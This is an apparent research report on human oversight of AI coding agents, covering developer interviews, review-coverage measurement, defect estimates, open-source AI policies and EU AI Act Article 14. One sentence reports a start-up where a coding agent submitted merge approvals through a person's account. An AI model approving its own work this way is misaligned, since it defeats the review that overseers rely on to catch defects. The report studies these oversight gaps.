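In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, for about an hour each, in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

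The developers tried to control agents in four ways. They set limits beforehand, planned the task together with the agent, occasionally watched it work, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched in real time, partly because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Most of the discussion was about reviewing the result, and Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used for it:

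- **Trusting the plan.** Some developers checked the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it.
- **Trusting the tests.** Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that if people could fully guarantee the test cases, nobody would need to look at the source code at all.
- **Skimming.** Developers glanced over summaries, explanations or the names of functions and looked for anything odd.
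- **Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground.** A developer who didn't know a software library generally had to accept how the agent used it.

The fourth shortcut is automation bias, which a count of lines read can miss. One participant had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit", the developer said, while admitting to being no judge of Go. The developer may have had plenty of time but lacked the competence to review the code.

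Other participants were much stricter. One read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on that person to know exactly how the code worked. But careful review of an agent's work is tiring because when a developer asks the agent to fix one problem, it may change other parts of the code too, so the developer has to read everything again.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than people can absorb. This seems fair for a prototype that nobody will rely on, and the developers did give agents more freedom on prototypes. It is harder to accept for the override function of a high-risk system. Trusting the tests is a particular concern there, because they may be based on the agent's misreading of the request. The study shows that experienced users take these shortcuts, but 17 interviews cannot show how common they are.

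### What reviewers say about trust and evidence

A larger study suggests that reviewers are wary of AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Each respondent answered matching questions about code changes written mainly by people and those written mainly by AI.

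| Share of respondents | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Have high or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Most often approve because they have reasoned through all critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Most often approve because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Would block approval if they could not verify one part in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |

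Respondents also said they run or inspect the tests more often when checking complicated logic in AI-written code (65.0%) than in human-written code (52.1%). About a fifth rewrite some of that logic themselves, roughly twice the share for human-written code. Those who found AI-written changes harder to approve most often blamed missing knowledge of the project, such as business rules that are not in the code.

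These answers are hard to reconcile with the interviews, in which several developers relied on passing tests instead of reading the code. This may be because the interviewed developers were checking work they had delegated themselves, while the survey asked about pull requests, which often come from someone else. Survey respondents may also have described their reviewing as more careful than it is, since few professionals will tell a researcher that they approve code without understanding it.

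In the same survey, reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 77.8% of respondents said they had seen an increase in pull requests needing review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. To protect their time, 66.5% wanted the automated checks or tests to pass before they started reading, and 56.9% wanted a clear description of the change first. Almost two thirds were more likely to postpone or skip an AI-written change if its description was vague.

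Passing the automated checks was often not enough for approval. For a change that reorganises code and is supposed to leave its behaviour unchanged, 52.3% of respondents were likely to accept a human-written version without further explanation, while 19.7% were likely to accept an AI-written one. The true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than this gap, because the question about AI-written code always came second and mentioned additional explanation from a human.

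Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 developers at SAP, Ericsson, JetBrains, Gradle and a large European bank for *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*. The median respondent spent about three hours a week on code review. In five years, 47% expected to spend more time on it and 23% expected to spend less. If agents multiply the amount of code and reviewers add only an hour or two a week, reviewers will have less time for each line.

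### How many defects reviewers catch

None of these surveys and interviews measured whether reviewers catch defects. In an experiment that Rahman and colleagues describe, Singh and colleagues came closer by asking 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision to a piece of code. They varied the code's complexity and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or to AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

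This is a reason for caution about the survey answers, because reviewers may sincerely trust AI-written code less and still make much the same decisions about it. The experiment also suggests that a company would gain more from making its agents submit small, simple changes than from labelling their work as AI-written.

A smaller laboratory study found partly contrary results. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, Tang and colleagues gave 28 students code to check and repair. Students who knew that a language model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better on some measures. Tang's participants had to repair code, while Singh's only had to accept or reject it. The label may help people who are already working through the code in detail.

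Neither experiment gives a detection rate that a provider could apply to its own reviewers, because the participants weren't working at the end of a long day on an agent's 600-line change to a product they knew. A provider that wants such a figure would have to measure it, for instance by planting defects in code and counting how many its reviewers find.

### Ben Green's critique of oversight rules

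Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms in government, doubts that rules requiring human oversight protect people at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examined 41 policies and made an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and often fail to notice errors.
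3. The oversight requirement therefore does not remove the risk, but it makes the algorithm look acceptable.
4. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the person who was supposed to be watching, and the people who chose the algorithm escape it.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and let the public scrutinise the justification and the evidence before going ahead.

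The argument also applies to code review. A company might let its agents write ten times as much code because "an engineer approves everything", without checking how much code the engineers can still read. After an incident, the pull request would show which engineer clicked "approve", but not which manager set the release targets.

Code review differs most from Green's cases at step 2. An official who sees a defendant's reoffending risk score can't test it, and may not learn for years whether it was right. A code reviewer can run the software, try an unusual input and see the result within minutes. Code reviewers are therefore more likely to succeed than many overseers of government algorithms, if they have the time.

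The legal scholar Johann Laux shares many of Green's worries but draws a less pessimistic conclusion. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Laux accepts human fallibility and proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will fail, as democracies do with public officials. The proposed principles include collective decisions, accountability and transparency. In a software company, this might mean two reviewers for critical code and regular checks on the reviewers.

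Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an effective overseer needs enough power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The last two add to the six conditions above, because a reviewer can be competent, informed and free to refuse, and still be too tired, or too interested in a bonus for shipping on time, to review the code properly. On this view, oversight fails for reasons that an organisation can identify and often fix.

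The disagreement is largely about whether anyone checks that the fixes work. Article 14 requires a system to enable its overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness does not remove it. A warning in the onboarding course won't help a reviewer who has forty pull requests waiting. Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act pays too little attention to design and working conditions as causes of the bias.

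### Testing whether oversight works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance with Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist to check, for example, whether the overseer has had training and whether a stop button exists. Or researchers could have overseers monitor the system for a set period and measure whether the overseers detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override the right decisions.

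Checklists require few resources, but a company can tick every box even if its overseers catch no problems. Empirical tests show whether oversight works, but they need expertise in studying human behaviour, and the results may not apply to another system or team. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat them, for example after an update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, using an empirical test when the checklist gives no clear result. They also warn that without concrete standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one.

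The proposal concerns the people who oversee a running system under Article 14. For code review, the checklist would cover whether the company requires approval, whether the reviewer is trained in the relevant language and whether the author can approve their own change. The empirical test would be an exercise with planted defects. A company with many teams could use the checklist everywhere and reserve the exercise for code that can defeat human oversight, such as the override function. This answers part of Green's critique, because the company would have evidence about its reviewers before relying on them. It would not settle whether the company should use AI to rank applicants at all.

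### What open-source projects require

Open-source projects accept code from strangers, and many now have written rules about AI. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, found an AI policy in 118 of 1,000 popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Of those 118, 88 require a human in the loop, which usually means that the contributor who used the AI has to review the code, understand it and be able to explain it. The project's own reviewers look at it afterwards.

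*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026), a follow-up study of 281 policies, found that 67.3% require a high level of human involvement and 43.4% make the human contributor accountable for the code. The sample and categories both differ from those behind the earlier count of 88 in 118, so the 67.3% doesn't show that projects have relaxed their requirements. Only nine policies explicitly accept less human involvement, and the remaining 83 don't address it. Under one of the nine, from the gemini-voyager project, contributors need not fully understand every line the agent wrote.

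These figures describe only projects that have a policy, and most popular projects don't seem to have one. Hora and colleagues found a policy in only 245 of the 2,000 repositories they searched. The policies also don't show what contributors do. Closing the pull request is the most common countermeasure that projects name against low-quality AI contributions. Apache Flink, a data-processing project, lists warning signs that would be useful in any company, including "tests that do not exercise the change".

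LLVM, a widely used collection of tools for building compilers, has one of the more demanding policies. Contributors "must read and review all LLM-generated code or text" before asking anyone else to review it. They are fully accountable for it and should be able to answer questions about it. The policy also bans agents from acting in the project's spaces without human approval, except for one bot that maintains build files. The stated purpose of these rules is to protect maintainers' time, since a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time spent reviewing it.

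### Is LLVM stricter than Article 14?

Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, compared the AI policies of six open-source organisations and concluded that LLVM sets a stricter standard of oversight than Article 14. They reason that Article 14 requires the capacity for oversight, while LLVM requires contributors to demonstrate that they understand their code.

Part of this depends on a condition that isn't in LLVM's policy. Manita and Amari write that contributors must answer reviewers' questions without referring back to the AI. The LLVM text they quote says only that contributors "should be able to answer questions about their work during review". Elsewhere the policy discourages people from passing maintainers' feedback to a language model, but it doesn't require them to answer unaided. The terminal program Ghostty does have such a rule. Its policy, which Hora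 and Robbes reproduce, tells people not to contribute if they can't explain their changes "without the aid of AI tools".

LLVM's AI policy and Article 14 govern different things. The policy regulates what a contributor does before other people review the code, while Article 14 regulates how a high-risk AI system is built, so that people can oversee it in use. The policy is stricter about whether someone has to read AI-written code before passing it on, which Article 14 doesn't mention, but Article 14 is stricter about whether people can stop a running system or reverse its output, which the policy doesn't cover.

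The comparison still has a narrower use, because asking reviewers to explain a change is a simple test for nominal approval. An engineer who approved the fix to the nightly recalculation should be able to say what happens to a recruiter's changes when a new application arrives. A company can adopt this test as good practice without claiming that Article 14 requires it.

### Hard cases

#### Approval within seconds

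An engineer who approves a pull request 20 seconds after opening it has enough time to check a spelling correction in a menu, but not to review 2,000 lines of code, which would mean reading 100 lines a second. Any real examination of the larger change must have happened elsewhere.

An engineer who spends little time on the approval page may have already read the code on their own computer or gone through it with a colleague. A short time on the page is therefore a reason to ask questions, not proof of nominal approval. A long time is even weaker evidence of meaningful review, because the engineer may have left the page open during lunch. For a large change to the override function, a sensible default is to treat a 20-second approval as nominal unless the engineer can explain the change or point to an earlier examination.

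#### Approval by the person who wrote the prompt

A developer who asks the agent for a change, then reads and approves the result, knows better than anyone what the request meant and can spot a misreading that a stranger would miss. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 57.5% of respondents said that the expertise of the person who prompted the AI influences how much they trust the code.

However, the person who wrote the prompt will find it hard to notice what it left out. Someone who asked the agent to "save the recruiter's new ranking" will check that the software saves it, and may never think about the nightly recalculation. LLVM deals with this by treating the person who used the AI as the author. That person must read the code, but the project still reviews it afterwards.

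A company could reasonably let prompt authors approve their own low-risk changes, but a second person should read changes to code that recruiters depend on to override or stop the system. This second review is good practice, but the AI Act does not require it. The Act's two-person check covers only biometric identification.

#### Reliance on an AI summary

A reviewer might approve a change across 40 files after reading an AI-written summary. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did similar things. One had the agent diagram how data moved through a large pull request, to check that the main parts were in place and properly connected.

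Such aids can improve a review if they help the reviewer decide where to look. A summary might show that 38 of the files contain only renamed variables, leaving more time for the other two. But a reviewer who reads only the summary has not reviewed the code. If the agent that wrote the code also wrote the summary, it may well describe what the code was supposed to do rather than what it does. One of the developers surveyed by Dorner and colleagues expected the same problem when AI both writes and reviews code: "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it". Using a different model may reduce this risk, but that does not settle how far an AI reviewer can replace a human one.

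The Working Party's requirement to consider all the relevant data helps here, again by analogy. The reviewer has to look at the code the decision depends on, but doesn't have to read 38 files of renamed variables with equal care. A company can test whether reviewers do this by planting a defect that the summary leaves out. If reviewers with the summary regularly miss the defect while reviewers without a summary find it, the summary is making the review worse.

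## Full, partial and absent review: definitions and measurement

Suppose the coding agent makes 100 changes for the next release of the CV-screening software, 20,000 lines in total. Ninety of them are small, averaging 20 lines, and the provider's engineers review each one properly. The other ten average 1,820 lines, and nobody opens them. The provider could truthfully say that people reviewed 90% of the changes or 9% of the lines.

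Both figures are review coverage, meaning the share of AI-generated code, counted in a stated unit, that a person has reviewed. Coverage has three levels:

- **Full review:** a person reviewed all the AI-generated code within a stated scope.
- **Partial review:** a person reviewed some of it.
- **Absent review:** no person reviewed any of it.

These labels give little information unless the provider states the unit and the scope. "Partial" applies to the release above, but it would also apply to one in which engineers read everything except a single spelling correction.

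### Choosing a unit and a scope

Measuring review coverage by the share of changes reviewed fits how engineers work, because they approve or reject a whole change at a time. But it gives a corrected typo the same weight as a new ranking function. Counting lines avoids this, but 5,000 lines of translated menu text can then outweigh a ten-line edit to the override function. Counting files is awkward because files keep changing: if an engineer read a file in March and the agent rewrote half of it in April, it is unclear whether the file still counts as reviewed. Releases are the coarsest unit. A company that says "a person reviews every release" may mean that someone read all the code, or that a manager signed a form.

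Whether review coverage is measured by changes or by lines of code mattered less when people wrote the code. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) calculated coverage both by changes and by lines added and removed in three open-source projects. The two measures were so closely correlated that the study kept only the count of changes. With agents, the share of lines reviewed could easily fall below the share of changes reviewed, since a tired reviewer is most likely to skip the longest changes.

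The scope of a review includes when it happens and which version of the code it covers. A review before merge can keep a defect out of the shared codebase. A review after merge but before release can still protect recruiters and applicants, while a review after release can only shorten their exposure to the defect. Approval applies only to the version reviewed, so an approval on Monday does not cover edits that the agent adds on Tuesday.

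The place is the part of the code that the review claim covers. A provider might review only the code behind the ranking, the log and the override function, but all of it. The provider can honestly call this full review of the safety-relevant code or partial review of the product, if it states the scope. The scope also has to include code that can interfere with those functions, such as the nightly recalculation.

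### Absent review and unrecorded review

Absent review means nobody read the code. Review is unrecorded if no evidence shows whether anybody read it. An engineer who reads a change on their own computer and merges it without comment leaves the same record as one who merges it unread.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests from fairly popular GitHub projects. It found no recorded review for 61.4% of them and visible human participation in only 15.9%. It counted pull requests without comments as unreviewed because the data didn't identify silent approvals, and it warns that maintainers may inspect code without leaving a trace. At least 15.9% of the pull requests therefore had some human involvement, but how many of the others did is unknown.

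When records don't show whether some changes were reviewed, a provider can report review coverage as a range. Suppose that, out of 1,000 changes, the records show that people reviewed 600 and did not review 150, but are unclear about the other 250. Coverage is 60% if nobody reviewed those 250 and 85% if people reviewed all of them. Reporting only the 60% figure is cautious, but it assumes that nobody reviewed the 250 unclear changes.

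The accuracy of the range depends on the accuracy of the underlying records, which can also overstate how much code people reviewed. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a start-up where 71 of 263 merges had only an approval that a coding agent had submitted through a person's account.

### Existing scales

Several projects have published labels that a provider could adopt. GCVE's *AI-Assisted Vulnerability Information Annotation* (2026) is a format for marking AI-assisted content in published records of security flaws. revaise's *HumanOversightLevel* is a list of settings for how much human oversight AI outputs require. humancov is an open-source tool that reads a short header in each source file and calculates how many AI-written files a person has reviewed. *A Proposal for Voluntary AI Disclosure in OCaml Code* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) suggests labels for software written in OCaml.

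| Scale | What it labels | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| GCVE | A vulnerability record, or one field of it | None, partial, full |
| revaise | The oversight that AI outputs require | Full, random sample, confidence-based, exceptions only, minimal, none |
| humancov | A source file | True, false, partial |
| Madhavapeddy | A package, a module or a single definition | None, AI-assisted, AI-generated, autonomous |

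GCVE's levels are the closest match to full, partial and absent review, and its format requires publishers to state whether a label applies to the whole record or to one field. But it defines "partial" only as "some human review was performed", which could mean anything from one sentence to all but one. GCVE recommends, but does not strictly require, a review status for AI-assisted content, so the status can be missing. A missing status is different from "none", which GCVE defines as no human review.

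The revaise settings are more specific about partial review, because they distinguish a random sample from a selection based on the AI's own confidence or on errors. This distinction greatly affects what a provider can conclude about the code nobody read. However, the settings describe the oversight required rather than the review done, so a team with a "full review" policy may have reviewed only half of its code.

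In Madhavapeddy's proposal, a missing label means "unknown", and an author who used no AI has to say so. Review labels should also default to "unknown". The proposal's levels suit review labels less well, because they combine who wrote the code with whether anyone checked it. "AI-generated" means that a person prompted and reviewed the code, and "autonomous" means that there was no human oversight. A module that a person requested but never read fits neither label well. Madhavapeddy also changes "AI-generated" to "AI-assisted" after editing the code during review, so a review that finds nothing to fix leaves the label unchanged.

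humancov is the only one of the four that produces a percentage, and it can make a software build fail if the percentage is below a chosen threshold. In its sample report, people have reviewed 21 of 28 AI-written files, or 75%. Two other files have no header, so the tool lists them as unknown and leaves them out of the calculation. If both were unreviewed AI-written files, coverage would be 21 out of 30, or 70%. An agent that forgets to add headers would therefore make the percentage look better.

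A provider could combine the useful parts of these scales in one statement: "Before merge, people reviewed all 40 changes that could affect the ranking, the log or the override function, and a random sample of 96 of the other 960. We have no record for 12 of the remaining 864." This is good practice, but the AI Act does not prescribe this format.

### How much AI-written code goes unreviewed

Estimates of the share of agent-written changes that people merge without human review range from about 14% to 90%. The studies covered different projects and counted different things as review.

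The highest figure comes largely from people working on their own projects. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examined 2,019 public pull requests by Claude Code users. Their authors merged 95% of them, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. About 70% of the pull requests from the main group of developers were in the author's own repository, where there may have been no colleague to ask. These authors may have read the code themselves, which Hua's figures would not show.

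*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined merged pull requests in the open-source repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI. It counted a pull request as reviewed if a person other than the author had submitted a formal review. Larger organisations reviewed more. The review rate was about 80% for pull requests with no detected AI use, and typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with it. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it. The rate was below 30% for 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of pull requests.

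Whether agent-written code gets more or less independent review than human-written code depends on whether the developer who invoked the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the human-written baseline of about 14% by early 2026. However, the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, and the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%.

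The result can also depend on whether a study counts all proposed changes or only merged ones. In a comparison of five repositories, *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that a third party approved 35% of agent-written pull requests and 53% of human-written ones. But people merged only 12% of the agent-written pull requests that lacked this approval, compared with 61% of the human-written ones. As a result, merged changes were more likely to have third-party approval if an agent wrote them. About 19% of merged agent-written changes lacked it, compared with about 36% of merged human-written ones, as calculated from these figures and the merge rates after approval.

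Some studies look for signs that a person influenced the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that 79.1% of 364 manually inspected, merged agent-written pull requests showed neither a feedback loop nor edits by a reviewer. People may still have reviewed them, since a careful engineer who finds nothing wrong leaves neither sign.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) probably has the most relevant figures for a commercial provider. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company had labelled about 90% of all pull requests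 as AI-authored.

The number of reviewers grew more slowly than the number of changes. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, and the share approved without comment stayed at around 50%. Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures don't measure how many approvals were nominal.

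### How coverage affects the number of defects

A simple formula shows how coverage and the quality of review work together:

escaped defects = N × p × (1 − s × d)

Here N is the number of changes, p is the average number of defects per change that remain after the automated checks, s is the share of those defects that are in reviewed code, and d is the share of defects in reviewed code that reviewers catch. The total number of defects is N × p. Reviewers can catch defects only in code they read, and they catch only some of those, so review removes a fraction s × d of the total.

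Suppose 1,000 changes contain 0.05 defects each on average, or 50 in total, and reviewers catch 60% of the defects in the changes they read. These figures are hypothetical. If the reviewers read a random 30% of the changes, the expected number of defects that escape is 50 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.6) = 41.

| Review of 1,000 changes | s | d | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 50 |
| A random 30% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 41 |
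| A 30% chosen for risk, holding 70% of the defects | 0.7 | 0.6 | 29 |
| All changes | 1 | 0.6 | 20 |
| All changes, by nominal approval | 1 | 0.1 | 45 |

Nominally approving every change leaves more defects than genuinely reviewing a random 30% of changes, although the company could report 100% coverage. Full review leaves fewer defects than reviewing the random 30% only if reviewers catch more than 18% of the defects.

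Full review compares less favorably with risk-based selection. Suppose a team has been reading the riskiest 300 of 1,000 changes and a manager tells it to read all of them with the same staff. If the extra load pushes the catch rate below 42%, more defects will escape than before. A company that cannot hire more reviewers may therefore get better protection from partial review, if it can predict well where the defects are.

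That condition is hard to meet because risky changes also tend to be complicated, and complexity made reviewers less reliable in the experiment by Singh and colleagues. If reviewers caught 40% of the defects in the selected changes instead of 60%, 36 defects would escape instead of 29. This would still be better than reviewing a random 30% of changes, but by a much smaller margin.

The formula uses the share of defects in reviewed code, which can differ greatly from the reported coverage. In the release with 90 small changes and ten huge ones, coverage was 90% when counted by changes. If defects are spread evenly over the lines, only about 9% of them were in reviewed code, and reviewers with a 60% catch rate would have found about 5% of all defects.

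The formula also counts every defect equally, so a misaligned invoice counts as much as a stop button that does not work. A provider should therefore apply the formula separately to the code that people rely on to oversee the system, where even one escaped defect may be too many.

### What a random sample shows about unread code

In the table, reviewing a random 30% of changes catches nine defects, while reviewing a risk-based 30% catches 21. However, the provider can generalize from the random sample to the 700 changes that nobody read.

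Suppose the engineers review 300 randomly chosen changes and find no defects. If 1% of all changes had a defect that these engineers would detect, the chance of a clean sample would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean sample even less likely, so the provider can say with 95% confidence that the rate of detectable defects is below about 1%. For any large sample in which the engineers find no defects, dividing three by the number of changes sampled gives approximately this upper limit.

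The 1% limit applies only to detectable defects, and reviewers miss some. If they catch 60% of defects, the limit on the true rate is 1% divided by 0.6, or about 1.7%. If they catch only 10%, the limit is about 10%, so a clean sample from careless reviewers is weak evidence of a low defect rate. The provider needs to estimate the catch rate separately, for example by planting defects and counting how many the reviewers find.

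A sample that does contain defects can also be used to estimate how many are in the unread changes. With the inputs from the table, the reviewers would expect to find nine defects in 300 changes, a rate of 3%. Dividing by the 60% catch rate gives an estimated true rate of 5%, or about 35 defects in the 700 unread changes. However, the 95% confidence interval for the detectable rate runs from about 1.4% to 5.6%, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2.3% to 9.3%, even if the catch rate is exactly right.

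Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random checks are needed to find at least one failure. Their checks are "comprehension audits", in which auditors question developers to see whether they understand their AI-assisted work, but the same calculation applies to code. If 5% of items fail, 45 checks have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, and 90 checks have a 99% chance. If 25% fail, 9 checks are enough for a 90% chance and 17 for a 99% chance. These figures hold only if a check always recognises a failure. If reviewers miss 40% of defects, a 90% chance at the 5% failure rate requires 76 checks instead of 45.

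A risk-selected sample cannot be used for such an estimate, because the reviewed changes differ systematically from the rest. In the example, reviewers of the riskiest 300 changes would find 21 defects, a rate of 7%. Correcting for missed defects and applying the result to all 1,000 changes would give about 117 defects, but there are only 50. Finding no defects in the sample would be just as hard to interpret, because the other changes might be even safer, or the agent might make its worst mistakes in code that everyone considers routine.

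A provider can get some of both benefits by reviewing all the risky changes and a random sample of the others. Bodkin and colleagues also recommend choosing a portion of audits at random, so that organisations can track trends. But a small random sample gives a weak guarantee. If engineers review 50 low-risk changes and find no defects, the rate of detectable defects among all low-risk changes could still be almost 6%, and the true defect rate nearly 10%.

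These estimates apply only to the population the reviewers sampled. If the provider switches to a new version of the coding agent halfway through a release, a sample from the first half is weak evidence about the second half.

### Do better-reviewed projects have fewer defects?

The classic study on this question predates coding agents. McIntosh and colleagues examined four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a framework for building applications, and the imaging toolkits VTK and ITK. For each component, they measured the share of changes that people had reviewed in the six months before release and the number of defects fixed in the six months after. Their statistical models accounted for other likely causes of defects, such as the component's size, earlier defects and number of contributors.

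Components with higher review coverage tended to have fewer defects, but the relationship was statistically significant in only two of the four releases. In the models, very low coverage was associated with up to two extra defects in a typical component, and low participation in review with up to five. McIntosh and colleagues measured participation by how often authors approved their own changes, how often reviewers covered more than 200 lines an hour, and how often nobody discussed a change.

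In version 5.0 of Qt, about 18% of the components with full review coverage still had a defect after release, compared with about 23% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. In version 5.1, the figures were 11% and 35%, and the difference was significant. In models that accounted for other causes of defects, however, coverage mattered in version 5.0 but not in 5.1. Because the results depend so much on the method, they only weakly support any particular coverage target.

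In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis on the original Qt data and on Google Chrome. They confirmed that the apparent effect of review depended heavily on which variables they included. Models without any review measures explained the defects as well or better. A component's size, earlier defects and authorship were much more reliable predictors.

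A provider can't cite these studies to show that raising its review coverage from 70% to 90% would prevent a given number of defects. The studies don't show that review is useless either. Nearly 90% of the Qt components already had full coverage, which leaves little variation to compare, and teams may review fragile components more carefully because they expect defects there.

He et al. provide more recent evidence from a company where human review coverage fell sharply. As output doubled, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change, usually because it caused a problem) declined slightly.

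With the same illustrative inputs, the formula would instead predict about a quarter more escaped defects per change when coverage falls from 89% to 68%, assuming that the unreviewed changes were no safer than the others. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught the defects that people no longer looked for, or the changes that engineers chose not to review were mostly harmless. Defects may also have increased without raising the revert rate.

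Revert rates miss quite a lot:

- **Problems that engineers repair with a new change.** He and colleagues partly checked for this. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. But the researchers couldn't see whether the fixes concerned the same files.
- **Slow damage.** Code can work today and be very hard to change next year.
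- **Growth in volume.** A constant 2% revert rate means 20 reverts in 1,000 changes and about 42 when output reaches 2,090. At this company, reverts per developer rose by an estimated factor of 1.4, more slowly than output but still a real increase for whoever has to deal with them.
- **Defects that nobody notices.** A recruiter whose ranking changes vanish overnight may never report it, so no engineer would undo the change responsible.

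He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out some loss of quality. This reading is fair for ordinary business software, where customers tend to complain when something breaks. It is less reassuring for a high-risk system, because a rejected applicant usually can't see that the software failed.

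## The legal weight of full and partial review

The AI Act does not grade code review as full, partial or absent. A provider does not gain a presumption of conformity because its engineers read every line of the CV-screening software, or breach the Act merely because they read a third of the lines.

The Act attaches consequences to human checking in three other places. Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm certain biometric matches. Article 6(3) mentions "proper human review" in one of its exceptions from high-risk status. Article 50(4) exempts some AI-written text from labelling if a person has reviewed it. None is about code, but they are the best available evidence of what EU legislators expect from a human check with legal effect.

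### Two people for a biometric match

Suppose a stadium uses cameras to match visitors to a list of banned fans, in a country whose law allows it. Under Article 14(5), the stadium may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If the stadium had two people check only a random sample of a tenth of its matches, it could act only on that tenth.

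Under Recital 73, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, the two people may come from one organisation or several, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The recital also states that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that automatic log entries could be a sufficient record of the two verifications. The two-person check does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

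Article 14(5) spells out a two-person check, including the number of people and their qualifications. A provider could argue that legislators would have done the same for code if they had wanted to require such a check there. This argument works well against the claim that Article 14 implicitly requires a second engineer to approve every change. It is weaker against a claim based on Article 15 or 17, because those articles set goals for development and mostly leave the methods to the provider.

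The comparison helps more with designing a review than with deciding whether the law requires one. The recital justifies the second check by the significant consequences of a wrong match, and the same reasoning supports having a second person review changes to the override function.

### "Proper human review" in Article 6(3)

One exception in Article 6(3) covers AI that looks for patterns in past human decisions, or for deviations from them. The recitals give the example of a system that detects inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. Such a system can stay out of the high-risk category if it is not meant to replace or influence the teacher's completed assessment "without proper human review".

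A human check has a lot of legal weight here, because the provider of an exempt system avoids the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the provider must still document its assessment and register the system in an EU database.

In its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the European Commission says that "proper" review should be meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer should consider the AI's result together with the elements of the original assessment, and the system should give information about any discrepancy it flags. A head teacher who changes a grade because the software flagged it, without looking at the exam again, would not meet this standard. By analogy, neither would an engineer who read an AI reviewer's comments but not the code change itself.

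Reviewing a system's code cannot bring the system under this exception, because the review it refers to concerns an assessment that a person has already completed, such as a grade. The CV-screening software would not qualify anyway, since it ranks applicants before the recruiter has assessed them. Even a tool that looks for deviations in past hiring decisions can fall outside the exception. In one of the Commission's examples, such a tool does not qualify because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

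### Human review of published text

Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August 2026, has much more detailed guidance. Under it, a newspaper that publishes an AI-written summary of a town council's decision has to disclose that AI wrote the text. The newspaper is exempt if a person has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it, and if a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for the publication.

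The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define human review as the "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Checking the facts is a minimum. The following do not count:

- a spelling or grammar check
- an automated review
- the mere existence of an editorial policy
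- a cursory approval by an editor who has not engaged with the substance

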